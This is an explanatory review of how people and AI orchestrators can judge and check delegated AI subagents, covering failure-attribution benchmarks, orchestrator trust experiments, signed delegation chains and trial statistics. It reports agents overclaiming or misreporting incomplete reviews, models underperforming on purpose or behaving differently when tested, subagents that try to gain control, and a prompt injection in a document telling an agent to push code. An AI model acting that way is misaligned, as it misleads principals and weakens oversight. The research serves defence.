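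| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | Sample of text logs from Who&When Pro | 85.4 | 80.3 |

These rows are not strictly comparable because they use different models and sets of logs. But a newer model doesn't account for all of DeFA's advantage over simpler methods. When Deng and colleagues had GLM-5.2 read the whole log at once, it found the right agent in 62.5 per cent of the Who&When logs and the right step in 17.9 per cent.

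The step that caused a failure is harder to identify than the agent responsible, partly because a log usually has many more steps than agents. This matters if the principal wants to correct the fault as well as assign blame. For example, if he knows only that a pricing agent was responsible, he can't tell whether it misread a file or made an arithmetic error.

Models' internal activations may also contain more information about the error than their answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of small open models. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a classifier found the right step in 47.6 per cent of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3 per cent. Since the classifier learned from labelled examples, it may partly have learned where errors tend to occur. Larger models, whose answers are already much better, may not show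 the same gap.

### Planted errors

The highest scores in the table come from Who&When Pro, a newer collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its makers took successful runs, introduced one error into each, and kept the runs that then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). So they know the cause of each failure without asking experts to judge it.

But a planted error can be easier to recognise than a natural one. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined the two systems in the collection that record the agents' reasoning. They trained a simple classifier on the words of one step at a time, so it couldn't check a claim against earlier steps. It still found the faulty step in 95 to 100 per cent of the runs.

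In one of these systems, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped straight after the planted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored almost 100 per cent. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, the same models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points. Untrained models lost no more than 9 points, so they had relied much less on the missing reasoning as a clue. DeFA's models were not specially trained on the collection either, but its score of 80.3 per cent was still measured on planted errors.

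Another collection, AFTraj, includes both planted and natural failures. A classifier that read one turn at a time was right on 65.7 per cent of the planted errors but only 20.0 per cent of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1 and 54.5 per cent respectively. The comparison isn't perfect because the two groups also contain different kinds of task. Even so, John should give more weight to results on natural failures when judging how well a method will work on his own agents.

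### What the human labels are worth

Natural failures pose a different problem because experts may disagree about the cause. The three experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels. They discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, then checked one another's work. The final labels therefore show one answer for each log, even where the experts first disagreed.

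In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to go through 289 logs independently and mark every step that contributed to the failure, and kept the experts' disagreements. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2 per cent, exactly two marked 27.8 per cent, and only one marked 56.1 per cent.

Some of this disagreement arises because experts differ on how the agents should have done the task. One expert may think an agent should have searched the web before writing a program, and so regard the program as the mistake. Another may think starting with a program was reasonable and blame a later step.

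In and colleagues conclude that earlier tests made language models look worse than they are, because a model could give a defensible answer and still get no credit. But their figures don't show how often experts would disagree about which agent was responsible. Experts have more room to disagree when they mark every harmful step than when they name the earliest decisive error, and two experts who choose different steps may still blame the same agent.

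For John, an accuracy of 72.3 per cent means that the method agreed with the experts' final decision in 72.3 per cent of the logs. Some of the method's other answers may also be reasonable. Some of the labels the experts agreed on may be wrong, because they judged what a correction would have achieved by reading the log, without rerunning the task.

### What John can learn about one sub-delegate

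Northstar's proposal system has four agents: a coordinator, a web searcher, a file reader and a pricing agent. Suppose an attribution method names the responsible agent 72 per cent of the time, whichever agent that is, and each of the other three about 9.3 per cent of the time.

If all four agents are equally likely to cause a failure and the method names the pricing agent, there is a 72 per cent chance that the pricing agent was responsible. The sales manager could use that figure in place of a weight based on position. If each agent previously had three successes and no failures, the pricing agent's rating would fall from 0.80 to 0.70, and the other agents' ratings would fall to 0.79.

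Agents rarely cause equal shares of the failures, though, and the share has a large effect on how much one result means:

| Pricing agent's true share of all failures | Chance that it is responsible when the method names it |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 72 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 89 per cent |

In the top row, the method is usually wrong when it attributes a failure to the pricing agent. Other agents caused many failures, and the method mistakenly attributes some of them to the pricing agent. A single attribution is therefore weak evidence against an agent that has been reliable so far.

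The sales manager can learn more from many failures than from one. The three methods Zhang and colleagues used in 2025 were often wrong about which agent caused the failure in an individual run. But on the logs from the hand-built system, all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall.

Let q be the pricing agent's true share of the failures. The share in which the method names it is then, on average,

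0.72q + 0.093(1 − q)

If the method names the pricing agent in 20 of 100 failures, solving for q gives about 0.17. With 100 failures, a true share anywhere between about 5 and 30 per cent could easily produce this result by chance. With 1,000 failures and the same proportion, the range narrows to about 13 to 21 per cent.

To turn this share into a failure rate, the manager also needs to know how many proposals succeeded. If the 100 failures came from 1,000 proposals, the pricing agent probably caused about 17 failures, a rate of 1.7 per cent.

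This estimate depends on which agent the method names when it is wrong. Suppose it always names the pricing agent in those cases, because an error in a customer file often first shows up as a strange price. It would then name the pricing agent in 28 of 100 failures even if that agent had never made a decisive error. The manager therefore needs to know which agents the method tends to name wrongly, as well as its overall accuracy. She can estimate this by testing the method on failures whose causes she already knows.

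The 1.7 per cent also leaves out any pricing errors that the coordinator repaired, so the agent could spoil far more proposals under a less careful coordinator.

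## How AI orchestrators judge subagents, and how subagents behave under them

The sales manager at Northstar seldom has hundreds of labelled failures to work from. She may instead infer that the pricing agent's figure is perhaps right because the orchestrator chose that agent and used its figure. That inference assumes that the orchestrator judges its subagents well. If she also wants to use the pricing agent on her own, she has to assume that it works at least as well for her as it does under the orchestrator. Experiments from 2026 test fairly directly how well orchestrators judge subagents, but they hardly test whether a subagent works as well for someone who uses it without the orchestrator.

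### How labels affect an orchestrator's choice

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrustFork, a set of 1,890 tasks that test which subagents an orchestrator believes and which it allows to act. The orchestrator has four subagents and can change files only through them. One has private instructions that make it dangerous, for example by leading it to ignore a risk or try to gain control of the work. The other three serve the user. In one task, the user wants to free disk space with a cleaning program that would delete every cache directory.

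In some tasks, the orchestrator sees a label for each subagent, and the label may be false. Depending on the task, the label gives the model's name, its tier (frontier or efficient), or whether it belongs to the same model family as the orchestrator. In other tasks, the labels are hidden. The tasks also differ in how many subagents the orchestrator must consult.

Mao and colleagues tested eight models as orchestrators, a stronger and a cheaper one from each of four developers. All eight ran in OpenCode, and some also ran in OpenClaw or Pi. These three programs are harnesses, which run the agents and carry messages between them. The 16 combinations of model and harness produced 27,826 valid runs.

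False labels had a large effect on which subagents the orchestrator heard from, and a smaller one on which of them determined what was done. The figures below are for OpenCode:

| Label and outcome | True label (% of tasks) | False label (% of tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Family: the orchestrator obtains the dangerous response | 25.9 | 74.6 |
| Family: the dangerous response governs what is done | 18.1 | 25.3 |
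| Tier: the dangerous subagent is in the first call | 12.3 | 33.9 |
| Model name: the dangerous subagent is in the first call | 21.9 | 33.5 |

An orchestrator that followed one of its four subagents at random would follow the dangerous one 25 per cent of the time. The orchestrators did slightly better than this when the family labels were true, and no better when they were false. The comparison is rough, because in some tasks nobody carries out any action. But it suggests that a principal learns little about a subagent from seeing an orchestrator act on its advice. The chance that the subagent is safe rises from 75 per cent to about 82 per cent at best.

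Some of the difference may be due to the models rather than the labels. Each scenario has 63 tasks, one for every combination of seven labellings, three dangerous goals and three consultation rules. Each task uses one of four sets of models, so the models behind a true label and a false one can differ, as they do in the paper's examples of how a label shifts control.

Mao and colleagues also looked at runs in which another subagent's evidence contradicted the dangerous advice. The orchestrator still took the advice, or let the dangerous subagent act, in an average of 72.0 per cent of these cases. This is a simple average across the 16 systems, which ranged from 48 to 100 per cent. Such contradictions were uncommon, so the figures for some systems are probably based on few cases. Mao and colleagues count 760 runs, under 3 per cent of the total, in which the dangerous subagent kept its authority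 after being contradicted.

When the orchestrator could choose how many subagents to consult, it received no evidence against any response in 73.2 per cent of tasks. Consulting all four reduced this to 48.8 per cent, but the orchestrator made poor use of their responses. Where one response recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0 per cent of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0 per cent.

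With MiniMax-M3 as orchestrator, proving that the labels were genuine increased the harm left at the end of the task in all three harnesses, though only slightly in OpenClaw. This is probably because a genuine label identifies the model but not its private instructions. The label can be evidence of competence, but the danger in these tasks comes from what the subagent is trying to do. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, but the final harm rose slightly in two of the harnesses.

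Other labels, such as "human expert" and "algorithm", may be harder to correct for. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), language models rated their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm for 27 tasks, from estimating air traffic to recommending music. A principal could allow for a model that always favoured one side, but she has no fixed correction for an inconsistent bias.

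TrustFork is a severe test of the delegate's judgement, because one subagent in four is dangerous by design. The sales manager therefore can't use the 72.0 per cent figure to estimate how often her coordinator accepts an ordinary pricing mistake. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the runs. On a sample of 96, it agreed with human experts 92.7 per cent of the time about whether a dangerous subagent had kept its authority despite contrary evidence.

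### Reasoning from a partner's record

An orchestrator can misjudge a subagent because it doesn't recognise bad work, or because it draws the wrong conclusion from a record it understands. Chu and Huang (2026) test for the second error in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*. They gave seven models 324 simulated scenarios with imperfect partners. Each scenario requires three decisions, such as whether to rely on a partner, test it or help it improve. The instructions give the relevant probabilities and costs, so they could calculate the best choice at every step.

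| Model | Best choice at all three steps (%) | Unnecessary tests (of 32 scenarios) | Accepted a short-term cost to learn when it paid (of 15 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5 | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7 | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3 | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3 | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5 | 14 | 3 |

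In one of the 15 scenarios in the last column, two advisers each propose a shipping route. Reserving both routes has an expected cost of 1.837 in the first round, slightly less than the 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But a model that reserves both learns only that at least one route worked, while a model that relies on one adviser finds out whether that adviser was right, which it can use later. Over all three rounds, relying on one adviser has the lower expected cost, 8.68 compared with 9.28 for reserving both.

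Claude Sonnet 5 nearly always missed this kind of opportunity, although it was willing to pay for information. Seven of these scenarios have a counterpart in which the best first move is to buy an audit. Sonnet bought the audit in all seven counterparts, but it never chose the more informative way of dividing the work in the seven originals. It also bought 29 of the 32 tests that weren't worth their price. An orchestrator that checks its subagents often may still be a poor judge of when to rely on them.

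Models could also respond to evidence in the right direction but go too far. In one scenario, the best policy is to keep a partner on the ordinary contract after a success and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet instead chose the performance contract after a success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure.

GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly perfect in these scenarios. Yet in TrustFork, running in OpenCode, it still followed the dangerous subagent in 48.6 per cent of the cases where another subagent had contradicted the dangerous one. The tasks differ in many ways, but it seems important that Chu and Huang tell the model how reliable each kind of partner is, whereas a TrustFork orchestrator has to infer this from what the subagents send back. An orchestrator that reasons well about known odds may still fail to recognise bad work.

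Each model went through each scenario only once, so the scores don't show how much its choices would vary on a second attempt.

### What the orchestrator tells the principal

An orchestrator may have little except a subagent's own report to judge its work by. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a report is often the only account a later agent has of the work. In one of its cases, an agent merged some code, which passed 225 tests, then uploaded the result and reported "Done." The test results were real, but the agent had uploaded the code to a different branch from the one under review, so the user didn't have what they had asked for. An orchestrator that looked only at the test results would have missed the mistake.

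In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary reviewing jobs, such as checking a payments service before release, and compared the final report to the user with a record of what the agents had read. A file counted as covered if at least one line unique to it reached an agent. A report on an incomplete review counted as misleading if it claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap.

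In one experiment, six models did five such jobs, with 600 runs in which the lead agent had to use subagents and 600 in which it was not allowed to.

| Result | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files covered (%) | 86.9 | 97.3 |
| Planted defects reported (%) | 49.9 | 69.6 |
| Incomplete reviews (of 600) | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews with a misleading report (%) | 80.7 | 93.8 |

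Subagents improved the reviews but made the remaining gaps harder to see. The last row can make the results look worse than they were, because far fewer reviews were incomplete when agents used subagents. The number of misleading reports fell from about 276 to 183.

A user can have more confidence in a report that mentions no gap when the agent has delegated. Assuming that no complete review mentioned a gap, such a report came from a complete review about 48 per cent of the time without subagents (258 of 534) and 69 per cent of the time with them (405 of 588). Even with subagents, nearly a third of these reports came from incomplete reviews. The number of runs that admitted a gap fell from about 66 without subagents to 12 with them.

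These figures concern trust that the job will get done under the orchestrator. They don't show who was responsible for the misleading reports. A subagent may have falsely told the orchestrator that it had read everything, or the orchestrator may have left out a subagent's warning. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", in which case the principal gets the subagent's opinion of its own work in the orchestrator's words.

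Five jobs are a narrow sample, and Smyth and colleagues chose demanding ones because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

### The same model alone and as a subagent

Even when an orchestrator judges its subagents well, they may do worse for a principal who uses them directly. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared how six models handled requests they ought to refuse, both alone and under a delegating agent. The outcome under delegation was worse for some models and better for others.

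This is weak evidence that the role itself causes the shift. The test used only 49 tasks, and for two of the models the difference was two tasks. A language model judged the responses. The delegating agent was also under added pressure to perform, and the subagent received that agent's version of the request instead of the original. The shift could therefore come from what the subagent was told, regardless of who told it.

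Refusing a bad request also differs from doing good work on a reasonable one. Smyth and colleagues used ordinary tasks, but they compared a model working alone with a whole team, in which each subagent had only part of the job. Mao and colleagues always placed their subagents under an orchestrator. None of these experiments shows whether a pricing agent would calculate as accurately for the sales manager as for the coordinator.

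A developer could find out by running the same pricing jobs in three ways:

1. The manager gives the pricing agent an instruction.
2. The coordinator gives it the same instruction, word for word.
3. The coordinator writes its own instruction.

A difference between the first two versions would show that it matters who asks. A difference between the last two would show the effect of what the coordinator adds or leaves out. If only the wording matters, the manager can get the same quality by copying the coordinator's instructions. The developer would need about 680 runs of each version to detect a fall in accuracy from 90 to 85 per cent by the usual statistical standards.

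The orchestrator may also help a subagent during the task. Chu and Huang point out that success with guidance is limited evidence of what a partner can do without it, and 28 of their scenarios involve help that later ends. These scenarios test whether a model makes sensible decisions about such a partner, but they don't measure how well real subagents perform once the help stops.

### From one task to another

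A subagent with an excellent record may still be new to the task at hand. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) ask how far trust earned on one task should extend to a different one. People often trust someone with a whole category of work. For example, a programmer who wrote good Python code for one project seems a safe choice for the next. Miehling and colleagues call this an example of the halo effect, the tendency to let one good quality in someone influence how we judge their other qualities.

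An orchestrator that counts only experience with exactly the same task will rarely have enough evidence to delegate anything, but one that extends trust too freely will give work to agents that do it badly. A new agent has no record at all, which is called the cold-start problem.

The trade-off can be put into numbers with the counts used in subjective logic. Suppose the pricing agent has calculated 18 ordinary quotes without a mistake, and now has to price a contract in a foreign currency. Let each old success count as a fraction λ of a success at the new task. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected value for the new task is

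(18λ + 1) / (18λ + 2)

This is 0.95 if λ is 1, about 0.85 if λ is 0.25, and 0.50 if λ is 0. The choice of λ can therefore matter more than another dozen successful quotes. Miehling and colleagues pose the question but don't measure anything like λ. A developer could estimate λ by testing many agents on both kinds of task and seeing how well results on one predict results on the other.

In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, where the answer is known, a partner does two kinds of job, X and Y. It has a 0.70 chance of being good at each, independently of the other. It succeeds 90 per cent of the time at a job it is good at and 30 per cent of the time otherwise, so at first it has a 0.72 chance of succeeding at X.

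- After a success at X, the chance of succeeding at X again rises to 0.825.
- After a success or a failure at Y, the chance of succeeding at X doesn't change.
- A software update then has a 40 per cent chance of resetting the partner's quality at X, with good and bad equally likely. This lowers the 0.825 to 0.735.

After the update, the agent's earlier success provides little evidence of how it will perform. Developers often replace and modify AI models, so an agent's record can go out of date even if its name and task stay the same.

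Most of the models could ignore irrelevant evidence when the rules were this clear. Chu and Huang included five pairs of histories that differed but called for the same decision. In one such pair, a job at X followed either a success or a failure at Y. Five of the seven models got all five pairs right, and the other two got four. But the instructions for the X and Y jobs said the two were independent. A real orchestrator would have to guess whether skill with domestic quotes carries over to foreign ones.

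The other experiments give some reason for caution. Smyth and colleagues found that the number of files an agent covered depended strongly on which of five reviewing jobs it had, although all five involved reading files and reporting on them. In Mao and colleagues' tests, changing the harness alone altered the results. When dangerous advice was contradicted, MiniMax-M3 still followed it in 77.7 per cent of cases in OpenCode and 48.0 per cent in OpenClaw. So a record from one harness may be a poor guide to behaviour in another, even for the same model on the same tasks.

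Human principals may make the opposite mistake and hold on to an early impression too long. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites research in which users of multi-purpose AI systems changed their expectations only cautiously from one task to the next. If the sales manager's first few quotes go badly, she may avoid using the pricing agent for work it would do well.

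## Checking a sub-delegate directly

Northstar's sales manager can check the pricing agent herself instead of relying on the coordinator's opinion of it. She can ask for proof of whom the agent acts for and what it may do, check the prices it calculates, or give it trial jobs. But an agent with valid credentials can still calculate badly, and one correct price doesn't show that the next will be correct.

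### A signed chain of delegation

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose a way for an online service to confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has given it the necessary permission. They extend OpenID Connect and OAuth 2.0, which are existing standards for logging in to websites and for letting one application use a person's data in another. It works as follows:

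1. The user logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token (a signed digital record) that identifies the user.
2. The user registers the agent, which has its own token. This can list the agent's abilities and limitations.
3. The user signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens and sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires.
4. The agent presents its tokens to a service, which verifies them before granting access.

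According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, OAuth handles one step of delegation well, but a way to prove authority across several steps was still missing. A longer chain needs a new signed record at each step, and no agent should be able to pass on more authority than it received. Engineers call this narrowing of authority attenuation. At Northstar, it could look like this:

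| Permission | Coordinator | Pricing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Customer files | Read all files for this proposal | Read the order form |
| Price list | Read | Read |
| Email to customers | Send | None |
| Further delegation | One step | None |
| Valid for | One day | Ten minutes |

A service that receives the pricing agent's credentials checks that every signature in the chain is valid, that no step grants more authority than the one before, and that nothing has expired. If the pricing agent tries to email a customer, the service refuses, even if the coordinator told the agent to send the email. The limit on further delegation also protects the manager from agents she has never heard of, while disclosure rules would only tell her about them.

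Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, keep a live graph of who has delegated what to whom, and check it at every request. They prove that, if the access rules meet certain conditions, an agent can get a permission only when:

1. some human has that permission;
2. an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that human to the agent;
3. the agent has an active session in a part of the organisation that covers the resource.

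In one example, Alice asks a planning agent to work on a software project. The planner lets one agent, DocReader, read documents and another, Copilot, change the code. A design document contains a malicious instruction to push the code to production. DocReader may be fooled into trying, but the system blocks the push because DocReader has no permission to access the code.

This limits the damage, but some danger remains. DocReader reports to the planner, so it could still pass the instruction on. If the planner believes it, the planner can tell Copilot to push the code, and every delegation in that chain is valid. The proof also doesn't guarantee that authority narrows at each step. That depends on how the organisation defines its permissions, and Ibrahim and Li leave a formal treatment to future work.

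Such checks can be fast. In Ibrahim and Li's simulations based on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 recorded relations, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. *AIP* (2026) describes working software for signed chains. In its developers' tests, the software added 2.35 milliseconds to a task carried out by real agents, less than 0.1 per cent of the total time, and rejected all 600 attempted attacks. *InterSAGE* (2026) compares several such protocols and ranks AIP as one of the two that go furthest in building the narrowing into the credential itself. AIP's developers have yet to validate it on real work that passes between organisations.

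A signed chain covers only the agents that take part in the system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that if an orchestrator starts a subagent by some other route, the subagent has no credential and the limits don't bind it. Services that require a credential will reject it, but others may not. Authority can also become outdated during a task. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a subagent can keep working after the orchestrator has changed its plan, so someone also has to withdraw the subagent's permission.

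### Permission without competence or willingness

Suppose Peter arrives at the conference hall with a letter from Mary and a letter from John that lets Mary appoint helpers. If both signatures are genuine, the caretaker should let him in. But the letters don't show whether Peter can run a registration desk or will make an effort for John.

South and colleagues give an example of an AI agent whose permissions exceed its competence. The agent logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials and receives all the patient's records, including a video with a specialist's spoken assessment. It can read only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard warning that the doctor overlooks.

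One proposal is to list such limitations in the agent's credentials, so that the portal could ask a human to review the video. This would help if the list were accurate. But if a developer signs the statement "this agent can price contracts in foreign currencies", the signature proves only who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since. The sales manager should treat the claim as a recommendation and discount it.

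Willingness is even harder to certify. *SentinelAgent* (2026) describes a system for government agencies that checks both the authority and the purpose of each delegation. It enforces limits on authority with exact rules, which held up in its developers' attack tests, but it has to estimate whether new instructions still match the original purpose. Training its language model on 190 examples raised the share of malicious instructions it caught from 1.7 to 88.3 per cent, but the model did worse when attackers rephrased the instructions skilfully.

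Even if a principal could check a subagent's instructions perfectly, it wouldn't know how the subagent will act on them. As in Mao and colleagues' experiments, a principal can learn nothing about an agent's private instructions from its model name, even when the name is genuine.

### Signed reports and reputations

A principal often can't inspect every agent in a long chain. The agents may use incompatible systems, or a delegate may want to keep its suppliers secret. Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose that each agent check the one directly below it, sign a report on the work, and pass it up the chain along with any reports it has received. If John delegates to Mary and Mary delegates to Peter, John would check Mary's own work and whether she had properly checked Peter's.

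Responsibility follows the same path. If Peter's mistake costs John money, John claims from Mary, and Mary claims from Peter. For longer chains, Tomašev and colleagues add "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the principal for fresh authority.

If Mary signs a report to John that scores Peter's work 0.87 for quality, her signature makes it hard for her to deny giving that score, but it doesn't show that the work deserved it. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that John must be able to trust Mary's checking, and suggest that a third party certify it, though John then has to trust the certifier.

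Another proposal is to keep permanent public records of each agent's completed tasks. This would prevent an agent from hiding its failures, but the agent could still improve its record by accepting only easy jobs. Suppose one pricing agent gets 98 per cent of simple quotes right and would get 60 per cent of difficult ones right, but accepts only simple ones. Another gets 99 per cent of simple quotes and 80 per cent of difficult ones right, and accepts equal numbers of both. The first agent's record shows 98 per cent and the second's shows 89.5 per cent, although the second is better at both kinds of work.

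To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with signed credentials for particular skills. The sales manager could then look for a credential showing success with difficult quotes. She would still have to ask whether the clients who signed it were good judges, and whether the agent would work as well for her.

### Results that can be checked

When a principal can check the work itself, the character of whoever did it matters much less. Suppose the pricing agent is right with probability p, and a check catches a share c of its wrong prices without ever rejecting a correct one. Among the prices that pass, the share that are wrong is

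(1 − p)(1 − c) / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

The table compares a good agent with one that is wrong half the time:

| Share of wrong prices that the check catches | Wrong prices among those accepted, if the agent is right 90% of the time | Wrong prices among those accepted, if the agent is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

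With a 99 per cent check, the manager can rely more on an accepted price from the poor agent than on an unchecked price from the good one, but has to send back about half of the poor agent's work to be redone. With a 50 per cent check, the agent's own reliability still makes a large difference.

The manager now has to trust the check instead of the agent, which helps only if she has better evidence about the check than about the agent. A short program that adds up a column of prices is easy to test. A second language model is a weaker check, particularly if it shares the pricing agent's misconceptions.

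Many tasks are too large or too vague to check as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which the delegate keeps dividing a task until someone can verify each part, and only then hands the parts out. For example, the manager may not be able to tell at a glance whether $40,000 is the right price for a contract. But the coordinator could divide the job into reading the quantities from the order, looking up the unit prices, choosing the discount and doing the arithmetic. The manager can then compare the quantities with the order and the unit prices with the price list, and a program can check the arithmetic. If she checked only the arithmetic, she would not notice that the agent had read an order for 100 licences as 10.

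The proposal includes several ways to verify a part. The delegate can inspect it or hire an independent auditor. Several agents can judge it, with a reward for those who agree with the majority. A cryptographic proof can show that a particular program ran correctly on particular data without revealing the data, but it doesn't show that the program was right for the job.

Some work is hard to divide into checkable parts. People can disagree about whether a proposal is persuasive even when they use the same criteria. For such work, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the agent put up a deposit, which it can lose if the client complains in time and a panel agrees. This gives the agent's owner a stake in the result, but John would still depend on the panel's judgement.

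John also has to check the whole, because checking the parts separately can miss mistakes in how they fit together, such as a registration form that doesn't accept the free places Alice promised a sponsor.

Zhou and Zhang stress that completing a task doesn't prove that the agent stayed within its authority. The pricing agent could calculate the right price and also send the customer's file to an outside service. Tomašev and colleagues mention a worse case, in which an agent delivers working software with a hidden weakness that can be exploited later. Checking results can't replace permissions, which can limit this kind of harm.

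Tomašev and colleagues propose the framework but report no tests of it. They compare it with existing protocols, including A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, in which a client accepts a task marked as completed without further verification. They suggest adding a field to A2A that specifies the required proof, so that an agent unable to supply it would have to decline the job. *AESP* (2026), which describes a payment protocol for AI agents, matches each part of the framework to one of its own mechanisms, but this mapping doesn't test the framework.

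The closest thing to a test is software such as AIP, whose chained credentials use the same technology as one of the permission tokens that Tomašev and colleagues suggest. But AIP's attack tests concern permissions, so they don't show whether dividing tasks until someone can verify each part produces better work, or whether the benefit is worth the extra time and expense. Tomašev and colleagues expect that it won't be for short, routine tasks.

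### How many trials are enough

A result that passes a check shows that one piece of work was good. The principal needs a series of checked results to learn whether the next piece will be good too.

Suppose the sales manager wants evidence that the pricing agent is right more than 95 per cent of the time. If its true success rate were exactly 95 per cent, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5 per cent at n = 59, where it is about 4.8 per cent. Lower success rates would make 59 successes in a row even less likely. So if all 59 trials succeed, she can reject a success rate of 95 per cent or lower at the 5 per cent significance level. The number rises steeply with the standard she sets:

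| Success rate to rule out | Successes needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 80% or lower | 14 |
| 90% or lower | 29 |
| 95% or lower | 59 |
| 99% or lower | 299 |

Ten successes in a row may look impressive, but they rule out only rates of about 74 per cent or lower.

Many good agents will also fail the test. One that succeeds 99 per cent of the time has only a 55 per cent chance of completing 59 trials without a mistake. The manager could allow one failure, but she would then need 93 trials. She must choose the rule in advance, because if she restarts the count after every failure, even a mediocre agent will eventually succeed 59 times in a row.

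Testing many candidates causes a similar problem. If she tests 20 agents that are each right exactly 95 per cent of the time, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will pass. She should give the winner a fresh set of trials before she believes the result.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Fifty-nine registrations that Peter handles in one afternoon don't count as 59 independent trials, because they all depend on the same payment system and the same briefing from Mary.

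### Combining a recommendation with trials

John can't organise 59 meetings to test Peter, but he can combine a few trials with Mary's recommendation. Suppose he discounts her recommendation until it carries the weight of three good outcomes and no bad ones. With a base rate of 0.5, this gives the distribution Beta(4, 1), which has a mean of 0.80.

He then gives Peter ten small registration jobs, and six go well. He adds the successes to the first number and the failures to the second:

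Beta(4 + 6, 1 + 4) = Beta(10, 5)

The new mean is 10/15, or about 0.67, which lies between Mary's favourable report and the 0.60 that John observed. Without her recommendation, his estimate would be 7/12, or about 0.58.

The mean exceeds John's trust threshold of 0.55, but he can't be sure that Peter's true success rate does. On this distribution, the probability is about 83 per cent. If he needed a rate of at least 0.70, because Peter would be handling card details, the probability would be only 42 per cent. More trials would reduce this uncertainty and make Mary's recommendation matter less. After 60 successes in 100 trials, the estimate would be 0.61 with her recommendation and 0.60 without it.

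Adding the numbers treats Peter's work for Mary as if it were work for John. If John thinks her experience is only half as relevant to his case, he should count it as 1.5 good outcomes instead of three, which gives an estimate of 0.63. If he thinks it is irrelevant, he should use 0.58. He should also make sure Mary didn't base her opinion partly on the same ten jobs.

### Trials on the real terms

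Fifty-nine successes are good evidence of how a sub-delegate performs under the conditions of the trial, but the conditions of the job may differ. A common difference is that the sub-delegate has help from someone else in one but not the other. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) recommends keeping two success rates for a delegated agent, one for its uncorrected work, which measures the agent's competence, and one for the results after correction, which measures the quality of what the system delivers.

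The two rates can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the pricing agent is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the coordinator repairs nine in ten of its mistakes. The corrected prices are right 99 per cent of the time, so they have a 55 per cent chance of passing the 59-trial test, while the agent's uncorrected prices have a 0.2 per cent chance. If the manager plans to use the agent without the coordinator, she needs to test it that way.

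The same goes for the agent's tools and instructions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate a model together with the software that runs it, because they often credit the model with improvements that come from the software. When comparing two models, they should at least keep the software the same. The sales manager should therefore test the pricing agent with the files, time limits and permissions it will have in use. She should also send the instructions herself if she will be sending them later, since an agent's behaviour may depend on who delegates to it and how.

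The trial jobs should be a random sample of the real ones. Suppose a tenth of Northstar's quotes are in foreign currencies, and the agent gets half of those wrong but every domestic quote right. Its overall success rate is 95 per cent. If the manager tests it only on domestic quotes, it will pass any number of trials.

Willingness is the hardest thing to test because the subject may know about the test. Peter may take great care over ten trial jobs to win a contract, then take less care once he has it. AI systems can also behave differently when tested. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which advanced language models detected that they were being evaluated, and in which models deliberately underperformed on some tests. They conclude that good behaviour in an evaluation need not carry over to ordinary use.

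The sales manager can reduce this problem by continuing to check after the trial. If she inspects a random sample of ordinary quotes without revealing in advance which ones, the agent has less chance to treat them differently. These quotes also involve real customers, tools and deadlines, so she doesn't have to recreate them. But some mistakes will reach customers before she finds them, so she should start with small contracts.

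| Evidence | What it supports | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Identity | The name stays the same after someone changes the model or its private instructions. |
| Signed chain of delegation | Authority | The agent misuses a valid permission, or the work goes to an agent outside the system. |
| Delegate's signed report | Competence, and this result | The delegate judges badly or never checked the work. |
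| Public record of past jobs | Competence, and willingness toward past clients | The agent accepted only easy jobs. |
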